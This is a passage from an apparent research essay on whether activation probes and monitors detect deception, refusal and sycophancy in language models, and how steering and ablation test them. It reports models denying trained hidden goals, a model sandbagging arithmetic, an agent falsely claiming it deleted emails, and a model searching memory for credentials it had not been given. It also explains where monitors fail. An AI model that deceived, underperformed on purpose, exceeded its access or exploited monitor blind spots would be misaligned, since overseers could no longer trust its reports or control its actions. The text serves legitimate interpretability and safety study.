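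In the recital test, the system prompt tells Llama it is an actor rehearsing a scene, and the user gives it a line to recite: "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." Suppose Llama says the same sentence in another conversation, where it plays a student who really is trying to fool a teacher. A reviewer opens both flagged replies in a tool that colors each token by its position score.

The activations still differ between the two conversations, because they depend on the prompt. Write h_t for the activation at token t of the lie and h_t + δ_t for the activation at the same token of the recital. The scores then differ by

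(w·(h_t + δ_t) + c) − (w·h_t + c) = w·δ_t

The rehearsal affects the probe's score only through the component of δ_t along w. The invented scores below assume that the rehearsal lowers the score at every position by 0.3. The threshold for the average is 0.5.

| Words | Score in the lie | Score in the recital |
|---|---|---|
| My | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| grandmother | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| had | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| urgent | 1.8 | 1.5 |
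| surgery | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| last week | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Average | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The probe flags both replies. If the software scales its colors from each reply's lowest score to its highest, the two displays are identical, with "urgent surgery" in the deepest red. In a real model the shift would vary from token to token, so the colors would differ a little. But the rehearsal can't have much effect on the scores of a probe that flags at least 87% of recitals.

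A tool that traces the score back to the whole prompt would do somewhat better, because it could draw attention to the words about rehearsing by showing that they lowered the score by 0.3. It still wouldn't show how Llama's upper layers, which receive all of δ_t, treat the line. To find out, one could continue each conversation with a question about the grandmother's health and compare the answers.

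In these examples, the reviewer could tell from the system prompt, but not from the highlights, whether the model was acting or lying. The highlights would be most useful when the transcript leaves the model's intentions unclear, but they are of little help there because they can't distinguish acting from lying.

### What would count as intending to deceive

Better probes would need better examples, and it isn't clear who could label them. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai (who also worked on the Llama probes) and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome.

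The first difficulty is telling a strategy from a reflex. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then runs out to play, may be manipulating its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly skeptical would help to decide. The same doubt applies to a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. The model tells Alice false things, but it may not be trying to influence what she believes.

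Roleplay is a second difficulty. In one benchmark scenario, the president asks a Secret Service agent whether a facility is secure after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its "ramrod straight" posture and then assured the president that all was well. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, but Gemini seems to have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it very often named an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer.

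The insider-trading test has the same problem, since the scenario casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha. If Llama treats the scenario as a story, it is playing a character when it lies to the manager. Some of the probe responses counted as successes would then be of the same kind as those counted as false alarms on the recital.

Prompts can also change what a model believes, or at least how it behaves across a whole conversation. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt may have changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" would be honest.

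Falsehood is also hard to detect, though it might be an easier target than deception because it doesn't require any judgment about intent. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on LLaMA-30b to separate true statements from false ones. The probes were right 81–83% of the time on scientific facts, but only 37–41% of the time on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%.

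Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe learns to predict the label, and that many properties other than truth match the label almost perfectly on any dataset people can label with confidence. Examples are "true and commonly believed" and "true and contains no negation". People can't reliably label statements whose truth they don't know, which are the statements where a lie detector would be most useful.

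They add that a probe's predictions can be accurate without being the model's beliefs. Suppose someone forecasts stock prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them, and he buys stocks according to his own tips. Similarly, a probe can turn a model's activations into correct verdicts that play no part in what the model does.

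### More data and hidden goals

There has been progress since these probes, though an important test went badly at first. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) trained models to hold hidden beliefs and lie about them, then tried four lie detectors. When models were simply prompted to lie, all four detectors had worked better on more capable models. On the trained liars, the two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the model's written reasoning still did well, partly because Cooney's checks favored beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

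Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, respond with far more data and larger probes. They try to detect *knowing falsehoods*, statements the model believes are false, rather than intent. They count a model as believing a claim if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or if its training required it to learn the claim.

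The FIBS dataset has 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds. Most add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes or no answer to an existing exchange. A model that lied in the exchange can then admit it or lie again, and a model that told the truth can confirm or deny it. The label depends on the final answer, so a truthful confession counts as honest even though the conversation contains a lie. A probe that detected only the topic of deception would therefore fail on many of these examples.

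The team tried linear probes and several larger ones. The largest, the axial probe, is a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that combines activations from many tokens and six layers. When testing a probe, they often add a question about honesty and score the conversation twice, once with each answer filled in:

contrast = s(conversation, "Yes.") − s(conversation, "No.")

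Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out, so if "urgent surgery" adds 1.5 to each, the contrast doesn't change. This is a sensible remedy for the bias that Gupta and colleagues found, although it's unclear how an actor who has recited a false line should answer "Did you respond truthfully?" Running the recital and sarcasm prompts through these probes would show how much the remedy helps.

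On one benchmark, the best probes detected sabotage by software agents with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that read only the agents' actions. Tests in which the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie are more relevant here.

| Test | Why the researchers count the answer as a lie | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Political censorship | Chinese models give false answers on topics where they tend to know the truth | At least 0.98 for all four probes, except on the smallest model |
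| Hints | The model gave a different answer 10 times out of 10 without the hint | Near the maximum for the axial probe on Qwen3.5 models from 9 billion parameters up |
| Hidden goals | Researchers trained the goal into the model, along with denials | 0.904–0.997 for five of eight models; 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 for the others |

In the strictest comparison, two models deny having the same hidden goal, but one is lying and the other is telling the truth. With the models' written reasoning removed, the axial probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995. This is strong evidence that activations can contain information about a lie that the text does not.

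It also shows a limit of highlighting. The two transcripts match, so no word in them can explain why the scores differ. The difference comes from the models' weights, and an explanation would have to trace it through their internal computations. A tool that highlighted words in the denial would not show a reviewer the reason for the flag.

One of the paper's baselines gives some evidence about whether the models use this information. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. Across the eight models with hidden goals, this comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, about the same as the axial probe's 0.908. Those probabilities come from the end of the model's computation, so some information about the lie reaches the output, at least when the model is asked. The similar medians don't show that the probe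 and the output rely on the same signal.

The hidden-goal test has a weakness in its labels. The team kept only lies that a monitor had flagged in the model's written reasoning, and only honest denials that the monitor had not flagged. They removed the reasoning before running the probes, but the model had still spelled out every lie in the test. Smith and colleagues warn that researchers can't use such labels to check whether a detector works on deception that a model never spells out.

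The explanation for the probes' misses is also a little too convenient. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, but to behave normally for free users. At a 2% false alarm rate, the probes caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers and only 2% of the denials to free users. The team suggests that the persona for free users might "believe" it has no hidden goal. They say something similar about the model with an AUROC of 0.63, which Cooney had trained to do badly at mathematics. That suggestion has some support, because the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behavior, and a second method of reading activations also supported this reading. But if researchers can always reclassify a missed lie as an honest mistake, no miss can count against the probe. Evidence of what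 the model believes needs to come from something other than the probe.

What people mean by deception also includes misleading someone with statements that aren't false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably do this. Hollinsworth and colleagues say they don't try to detect it.

### Reading another model's transcript

The probes so far all read the activations of the model that produced the flagged reply, or of a model given the same words to say. In *AgentDecept* (2026), Zhang, Yan and colleagues read the activations of a different model. They gave agents everyday tasks in simulated apps and put them under pressure, for instance with a notice from a boss or a limit on searches. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible email threads.

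A language model judge labeled each transcript by comparing the agent's report with the record of what happened. *Falsification* is making an explicit claim that the record contradicts, *concealment* is leaving out an important fact the agent had seen, and *equivocation* is hiding such a fact behind evasive wording. These labels describe the report, not the agent's intent.

To build probes, the researchers fed complete transcripts to GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They saved its layer-27 activations on the agent's words and trained one linear probe for each type of deception. They scored each transcript by its highest-scoring token. The researchers tested the probes on 332 real Gemini transcripts.

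| Probe | Deceptive transcripts | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three types | 39 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The falsification probe ranks transcripts very well but catches only 7 of 37 positives at the strictest threshold and 21 at the next. With so few positives, a handful of transcripts could change these rates a lot. The combined test adds only two deceptive transcripts, so it provides almost no evidence about concealment or equivocation.

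The false alarm rates are also easy to misread because the researchers counted detections per transcript but false alarms per neutral turn. The benchmark's transcripts average 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would flag 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%, of harmless 16-turn transcripts, and a rate of 1% would flag about 15%. False alarms probably cluster in certain transcripts, which would lower both percentages, but both would still be well above the per-turn rates.

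Write h_G for GLM's activation. The probe's score for a Gemini transcript x is then

m(x) = σ(w·h_G(x) + c)

and no part of Gemini appears in it. An explanation of the score therefore gives information about GLM's lower layers, not Gemini's. If a person had typed the same transcript, GLM would compute the same activations, the probe would give the same score and the software would highlight the same words.

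The monitor can still be useful. In the email example, the quota error and the claim of success are both in the transcript, so a model reading it in order could register the contradiction. Highlighting the two passages would help a reviewer check the report against the record without access to Gemini's activations, which Google doesn't make public. The monitor would be working from the text alone, much like guardrails that classify prompts without seeing the protected model.

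But such a reader can't catch a lie that depends on what the other model believes. If GLM read the two identically worded denials of a hidden goal from *Telling FIBS*, its probe would have to give the lying model and the honest one the same score.

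## Refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness: detecting, steering and removing a direction

Researchers can easily see whether a model refuses a request, agrees with a user's mistake or picks a false answer, but checking whether it means to deceive someone is hard. For the behaviors that are easy to see, they can measure a probe's accuracy and also change the model's activations along the probe's direction while the model writes, to see whether the behavior changes.

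### Three tests of a direction

If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activation, then w·h measures how far the activation lies along that direction.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Compares w·h on texts with and without the behavior | The concept is decodable |
| Steer | Replaces h with h + αw | A push of size α is enough to change the behavior |
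| Remove | Replaces h with h − (w·h)w | The behavior depends at least partly on what lies along w |

Once the researcher removes the direction, w·h is zero for every text, so the probe gives every text the same score. Palit and colleagues removed features that fed into a probe's score. Removing the direction itself is more direct, because it eliminates the signal along that direction whatever produced it.

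Steering and removal both bring in the upper layers, which no explanation of the monitor covers. For small changes, the output's response depends on ∇g, its sensitivity to each coordinate of the activation:

change from steering ≈ α (∇g·w)

change from removal ≈ −(w·h)(∇g·w)

The two tests share the factor ∇g·w but can disagree, because the researcher chooses α while the text determines w·h. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model favors agreeing with a user by a margin of 1.5, that the text has moved the activation 2 units along w, and that each unit adds 0.1 to the margin. Removing the direction lowers the margin to 1.3, and the model still agrees. Steering by −20 units along w instead lowers it to −0.5, and the model disagrees. The direction passes the steering test but fails the removal test because it normally accounts for only 0.2 of the margin.

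### Refusal and sycophancy in four model families

In June 2026 an independent researcher ran all three tests on directions for refusal and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The experiments covered four model families and two ways of finding a direction. One was the *mean difference*, the average activation with the behavior minus the average without it. The other was the weight vector of a logistic regression, the more usual kind of probe. The researcher reports that larger steering pushes consistently changed the behavior more in every combination, but that removing the direction worked less reliably.

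| Model and behavior | Removing the mean difference | Removing the regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| Gemma-2, refusal | 3 points more refusals | Fewer refusals |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Less sycophancy | No clear effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | No reduction | No reduction at three of four training checkpoints |

Removing the refusal direction from Gemma-2 made refusals more common, when it should have made them rarer. The researcher attributes this to a trait correlated with refusal. The mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the two groups of prompts, so if refused prompts also tend to be longer or more formal, the direction mixes refusal with style, and removing it can remove more style than refusal.

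Suppose refusal is the first coordinate of the activation and style is the second, and the group averages differ by (1, 3). A prompt that calls for refusal but has an ordinary style sits at (1, 0). Removing the mixed direction moves it to (0.9, −0.3), keeping 90% of the refusal signal. But a prompt at (1, 3), the average for the group, moves to (0, 0) and loses the whole signal. The explanation therefore works for prompts whose style is unusual for their group, but it is less clear why refusals should survive on typical prompts.

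Some direct evidence supports the explanation. When the researcher corrected the Gemma-2 direction for the main way that prompts varied within each group, removing it lowered the refusal rate by 17 points instead of raising it by 3. The same correction hardly changed Llama-3's sycophancy direction, which had already worked without it.

The Mistral mean difference had an AUROC of 0.49, so it detected refusals no better than chance, and we wouldn't expect the model to depend on it. Yet steering reportedly worked for every combination, which presumably means that pushing the model along this direction still changed its refusals.

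The researcher also proposed a rule for choosing which direction to test, based on how far the correction turned it. With this rule, removal worked in 17 of 22 cases, and the rule's final check correctly flagged the other five. But this is one person's work on two behaviors, and the rule's threshold came from a gap in the same data. The researcher is least confident that it will transfer to other behaviors.

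Removal did work in most of the 22 cases, and in those cases an explanation of the probe gives some information about the model. Suppose a highlighter shows that the word "explosive" raised Llama-3's score on a refusal probe. The removal result shows that the probe's direction affects refusals in general, so the word probably made a refusal more likely. An auditor could test this by deleting the word and asking again. The removal result alone can't establish what happened on that prompt, because it measures a change in the average refusal rate, and the model may refuse some prompts for reasons that don't depend on this direction.

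### A perfect detector of invented places

A model can contain clear information that something is false and still repeat it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Google's Gemma-2-2B 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matching questions about real things. From the fifth layer on, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about things that don't exist.

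When the researchers added the mean difference between the two groups to the activations, the model declined to answer less often, which was also the opposite of the expected effect. When they removed the detecting component, the model began its answer with "Nor" with almost the same probability as before. That is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the component, because an answer that starts with "Norlandia" could go on to name a capital or to point out that there is no such country.

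The researchers built a second detector by taking the difference between the model's output weights for words that open cautious replies, such as "Unfortunately", and those for words that open confident ones. It also separated the two groups almost perfectly, but steering along it cut made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. The two detectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.11 (0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction). A monitor could use either detector with about the same accuracy, but the two explanations of its flags might have little in common.

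In Galeone and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-1B answered the real questions and declined all the invented ones, so information about which was which must have reached its output. They acknowledge this and suggest that the information took a route their directions don't capture. The result suggests that they go too far in concluding that detecting and acting are independent faculties.

One direction was enough to predict and steer a simpler behavior. The same Gemma model always puts a code fence (a line of backticks) around JSON, a common data format, unless told not to. The researchers computed a direction by subtracting the output weights for a fence from those for an opening brace. They could use this direction to predict which format was coming, and adding it removed the fence in every test, while none of 100 random directions of the same size did. This is not very surprising, because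 the direction came from the weights that determine the choice between those two tokens. Explaining a monitor that read this direction would therefore come close to explaining the model's choice.

### The best detector is rarely the best push

The two detectors in the Norlandia experiment came from quite different methods. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, instead moved gradually from one kind of direction to another and measured detection and steering along the way. Their family of directions is

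w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number the researcher chooses. With λ near zero, the formula corrects fully for the covariance and gives a *discriminant*, which is a filter in the sense used for brain decoders. As λ grows, the correction fades and the direction approaches the mean difference, which is a pattern.

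In the two-channel brain recording, channel 2 picks up only the disturbance. With the covariance matrix from that example and a mean difference of (1, 0), the formula gives a direction proportional to (1 + λ, −1).

| λ | Direction | Separation of the groups, relative to the best | Share of a push that lies along the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
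| 4 | (5, −1) | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 1.00 |

(Separation is the gap between the group averages divided by the spread within a group.)

Further down the table, detection gets worse, but the steering push gets closer to the actual difference between the groups. Removing a filter can also leave part of the signal behind. If the signal shifts the activation by (1, 0), deleting the direction (1, −1) leaves a shift of (0.5, 0.5), so half the signal in channel 1 survives. This may explain why removing the mean difference worked for sycophancy in Llama-3 and removing the regression direction didn't.

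Any large enough push will change a model somehow, so a fair comparison of directions has to account for side effects. Sadeghi and Becker applied each push to 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia and measured how much it changed the model's next-word probabilities. They compared directions at strengths that caused the same average change. They tested two concepts on versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They measured truthfulness by the model's margin between the true answer and the best false one, and sentiment by its preference for positive words after a review.

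In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The best probes detected the concepts better, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But for truthfulness, with side effects held equal, pushing along the best probe's direction moved the margin only 21% to 64% as much as pushing along the mean difference.

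A wider test covered ten layers in each model, and the separation held in 59 of 60 combinations. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference had almost no effect on the margin. The criterion for separation allows the best regions for probing and steering to overlap, but in 55 of the 59 combinations there was no overlap.

In the first sentiment run, a direction close to the best probe steered 76–100% as well as the mean difference, which seemed to contradict the truthfulness result. But the probe used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24. When both used the same text, the figure fell to 22–54%.

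The explanation seems to be mostly geometric. Sadeghi and Becker assumed that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects the behavior, and this assumption correctly predicted which region would steer best in all six combinations. The directions near the probe end had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. Their slightly smaller side effects allowed pushes 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which isn't enough to make up for the poor alignment.

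*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar gap between detection and steering in Llama-3.1-8B when it gets conflicting instructions, such as one to write JSON and another to write plain text. The direction that best separated the cases had a steering score of only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. An average of several probes, one for each kind of conflict, scored 0.530.

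These results make it harder to validate a monitor by steering. Developers choose probes for accuracy, so a deployed probe's direction is usually closer to the discriminant than to the mean difference. If steering along the probe's weights has little effect, the model may still use the concept, and the weights may just be a poor direction for steering it. If steering with the mean difference does change the behavior, that supports a claim about the concept but not about everything in the probe's score, because the weights may also correct for style or topic. An explanation of the score will include any such corrections.

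Sadeghi and Becker didn't test removing a direction. They measured margins and word preferences instead of complete answers, and a direction may change the margin without changing the chosen answer.

### Probes restricted to directions that affect the output

If an ordinary probe mixes directions the upper layers respond to with directions they mostly ignore, a developer could train it to use only the first kind. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, did this after working out what determines the effect of a small push. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of the next tokens associated with it. For a push v, the change in this total is approximately

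σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

The matrix J gives the response of each token's score to each coordinate of the activation, so it plays the same role as ∇g. The vector r has a 1 for each token associated with the concept and a 0 for the rest. Each token is weighted by its current probability in both the standard deviations σ and the correlation.

The first factor, *capacity*, is how much the push changes the output. The second, *responsiveness*, is high when the concept's tokens already have some probability but not nearly all of it. The third, *alignment*, is whether the push favors those tokens over others. In tests with 50 concepts and four model families, low capacity cut the effect of a push by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. With low alignment, the push could make the concept less likely.

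Capacity was concentrated in a small part of the activation space, equivalent at the median to between 23 and 47 directions out of several thousand, depending on the model. For each concept, Shafran and Geva found a space of up to 128 high-capacity directions and trained a linear probe confined to it. These *causal probes* detected the concept with a median accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes, but their median steering scores were 17% to 118% higher, depending on the model.

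So a probe can ignore most of the activation space and still detect nearly as well. This is useful for explanations, because a causal probe's score depends only on directions the upper layers are sensitive to. But this doesn't guarantee that the model uses the concept in the way the monitor's label suggests, because capacity includes any change in the output, even to words unrelated to the concept.

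The 3.4-point loss in accuracy may also matter more for a monitor than it first appears. The concepts tested included expressions of trust and geographic locations, in examples written by a language model. A misuse monitor has to work at very low false alarm rates, where a small loss in average accuracy can come with a large loss in detections. Training causal probes on misuse data and comparing them at a fixed false alarm rate would show whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

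The same analysis shows why a single steering result may not generalize. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", Shafran and Geva estimated how a push along the direction for green would affect the chance that the model answers "green". The estimated effect was 3.2 times larger for a push at the word "green" than at the end of the prompt, although the end had over three times the capacity. The best direction for promoting a concept also varied a lot between contexts. A direction taken from one context kept at most about 40% of its alignment in another. An auditor who tests a monitor's direction on short questions can't assume that it has the same effect in a long agent transcript.

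### When a push changes the behavior

Steering with a random direction is a useful control because it shows how much of a steering effect comes simply from disturbing the model. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering with a direction for correct answers, trained on 200 questions from a truthfulness benchmark, had an effect of 9.1 percentage points on the other 617. A random direction of the same size had an effect of −0.8 points, and one at right angles to the trained direction had an effect of −0.3 points, neither reliably different from zero.

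Random pushes sometimes have an effect. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward saying "I don't know" on trivia questions. When a model had been wrong and its answers varied between attempts, a push along the trained direction increased "I don't know" replies by 44, 30 and 18 points. Random pushes with the same side effect increased them by 7, 9 and 1 points. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that any push can change an uncertain answer, and that the trained direction adds to this effect.

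Without such a control, a researcher can also mistake higher reward during training for a real improvement. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven attempts to steer a model toward correct answers, using probe weights, mean differences, gradients and trained adapters. Outputs changed, but none of the attempts consistently improved success on new questions. One adapter earned more reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. The tests were small, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

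A control with random directions can't rule out the other problem, that the push is larger than any shift ordinary text produces. Researchers can check this by measuring how much the model's activations vary along the direction across ordinary texts. Bajwa and Poesio used pushes of a sensible size, equal to the gap between the two group averages. If a behavior changes only with a push ten times that size, the result is weak evidence that the direction controls the behavior in normal use.

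Even the sign of an effect can be misleading. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced that month, includes an example. In one transcript, the model was supposed to submit a signed code change but lacked the credentials, so it searched the computer's memory for them. A sparse autoencoder feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. We might expect strengthening the feature to cause more searching.

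Strengthening the feature strongly suppressed the search, often because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Weakening it also reduced the search, but here the model tried only ordinary methods and never considered looking in memory. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and its badness. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made the bad action more common before refusals took over at higher strengths.

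A monitor that reads this feature could be quite accurate, since the feature is active during risky behavior. An explanation of the monitor's flag might correctly identify the memory search. But a reviewer who concluded that the feature caused the search, and that strengthening it would cause more searching, would be wrong about how the model behaves at high steering strengths.

### When removal changes nothing

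A model may store the same information in more than one direction. Galeone's two nearly perpendicular detectors both separated invented places from real ones, so deleting one detector's direction would leave the other mostly intact. If the upper layers can use both, removing one may have no effect even though the model uses it. Removing several directions together would be a better test, although deleting more of the activation also increases the risk of general damage.

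Later layers can also compensate for a removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer, another often compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads, across a much broader range of text. The repair was imperfect and noisy, and the amount varied between heads.

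In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of this isn't really repair. They asked four 7-to-9-billion-parameter models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half the margin between the right verdict and the wrong one. Other neurons, which they call *counterweights*, reduced this margin even when nobody had interfered with the model.

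Instead of simply deleting the main neurons, they varied their signal by a dose λ. The normal model has λ = 1. At λ = 0 the signal is halfway between its values for a true statement and a matching false one, and at λ = −1 it has the value for the opposite kind of statement. Between 1 and −1, the contribution of a later neuron followed a straight line:

contribution = baseline + γλ

A counterweight has a negative γ, so its opposition shrinks as the main signal fades. The researchers tested 81 later components and found that 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. That proportion probably doesn't apply to the whole model, because they chose components whose output weights favored or suppressed words for true and false.

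Suppose a main neuron adds 10λ to the margin and a counterweight adds −4λ, so the margin is 6 at the normal λ = 1. At λ = 0, both contributions disappear, and the margin falls by 6 rather than 10. A researcher would conclude that something had repaired 4 points of damage, but the counterweight was already subtracting those points before the removal. A counterweight as strong as the main neuron could hide the neuron's effect completely. But in the experiments, reversing the main signal removed 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict, so counterweights seem more likely to shrink removal effects than to eliminate them.

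"Removing" a neuron or a probe's direction can mean setting its value to zero or to its average over a dataset, and either choice gives a different dose λ for each prompt. If ordinary texts have values of w·h between 8 and 12, setting it to zero takes every text far outside the normal range, and the model may break for reasons unrelated to the concept. Setting it to 10 also removes the differences between texts but disrupts the model much less. Two researchers who remove the same direction in these two ways could therefore report opposite results.

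Whether steering works also depends on the layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) includes test cases such as continuing the sequence "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". A small neural network could recover the right answer from Gemma-2-2B's activations at layer 5 more than 90% of the time, yet steering had no useful effect at layer 13 and worked well at layer 24. The model must use the information in some form, since it got most of these sequences right. The failure at layer 13 shows only that adding a steering vector there doesn't change the output in the intended way.

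### Changes during training

Each of these tests describes one version of a model. Developers first train a model to predict text and then *post-train* it to follow instructions and behave well, often producing many versions. Anthropic tried to trace changes in Mythos Preview's bad behavior over post-training to particular features. It reports that the same feature often influenced behavior differently at different stages, so a rise or fall in the feature's activity didn't by itself explain a change in behavior. It also found no clear relation between how strongly a feature affected the behavior and how much its activity had shifted.

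Searching the training data was sometimes more informative. The company searched for key phrases and commands from the unwanted behavior, and could trace some changes to examples that had rewarded very similar actions.

The system card gives no figures for how often the effects changed, and its experiments used autoencoder features, not the weights of deployed monitors. But the effect of a monitor's direction could change in the same way. Post-training might leave the lower layers' response to a dangerous request almost unchanged while changing what the upper layers do with it. The monitor's accuracy and highlights would stay the same, so neither would reveal the change. A developer who had shown that the old version of the model depended on the direction, by removing it, would have to repeat the test on the new version.

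## A board-game model whose probe found something it uses

Tests of whether language models use what a probe detects have given mixed results. The result was far clearer for a much smaller model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) decoded the board from the model's activations. When they edited the board encoded there, the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. They then used such edits to explain individual predictions.

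In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. One move can recolor discs on distant squares, so working out the board from a list of moves takes some computation.

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no boards or rules, and the model was trained to predict the next square. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain this, because a copy trained without the games that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, still made illegal predictions just 0.02% of the time.

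### Editing the board

The researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% at the model's best layer, but about 26% on an untrained network, so the probe was picking up something the model had learned.

That result didn't settle whether the model had computed the board. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board from simpler information in the activations. The result also didn't show that the model used the board to choose moves.

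To test this, Li and colleagues picked a square and changed the activation x until the probe read a different board, B′, with a disc of the opposite color there. They did this by gradient descent on the probe's loss L, with the probe's weights fixed:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's reading and α is the step size. They repeated the edit at several successive layers because later layers otherwise tended to restore the original disc.

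The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on the edited board. If N moves were legal, the researchers took the model's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its unedited predictions. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could have produced the edited board, so the model couldn't have memorized the right moves. It averaged 0.06 errors on these boards, compared with 2.59 for its unedited predictions.

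This is a stricter test than steering a language model toward refusal, where almost any large change to the activations might affect how often the model refuses. Here the prediction is a particular set of squares, which random damage to the activations would be very unlikely to produce.

### Latent saliency maps

Li and colleagues also used these edits to show which squares a predicted move depends on. For each square s, they flip its decoded state, let the model finish its computation, and record the new probability of the move:

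S_s = (probability before the edit) − (probability after flipping square s)

They color the board by these scores and call the result a *latent saliency map*.

Suppose Black is to move and five squares in a line are C4 (empty), D4 (white), E4 (white), F4 (black) and G4 (empty). Black can play C4, because it traps D4 and E4 against F4. Suppose also that no other line makes C4 legal and that the model divides its probability equally among ten legal moves. If the number of other legal moves stays the same, the scores should be roughly these:

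| Flipped square | Is C4 still legal? | New probability of C4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4, to black | No, the disc next to C4 is now Black's own | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| E4, to black | Yes, it still traps D4 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| F4, to white | No, there is no black disc at the far end | 0.00 | 0.10 |

E4 scores zero even though the move would recolor it. Li and colleagues saw this in their maps, where only the first of several trapped discs got a high score. The maps are also unreliable when two separate lines make a move legal, because flipping a disc in one line leaves the move legal through the other. Deleting one of two alarming words from a flagged message has the same problem, because the other word can keep the message flagged.

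Apart from these cases, the maps mostly highlighted the squares that made the predicted move legal. An experienced player could have guessed from the maps what the model had learned to do.

The maps explain the model even though they depend on a probe, because the probe only determines how to change the activation. They explain the probability of the model's next move, which the upper layers help compute. Replacing those layers would therefore change the maps, but not an attribution for the probe's own score. If the upper layers ignored the decoded board, flipping a square would have little effect and the maps would be nearly blank.

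However, the map doesn't cover the lower layers. It can show that the prediction depends on a black disc at F4, but finding which earlier moves led the model to represent that disc would require a separate attribution.

### "Black" and "white", or "mine" and "yours"

Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found that this explained the failure of the linear probes more simply than a complicated nonlinear representation of the board would. Some neurons responded to one arrangement of colors on odd moves and the reverse arrangement on even moves. Representing discs this way is more useful because the model predicts moves for both players.

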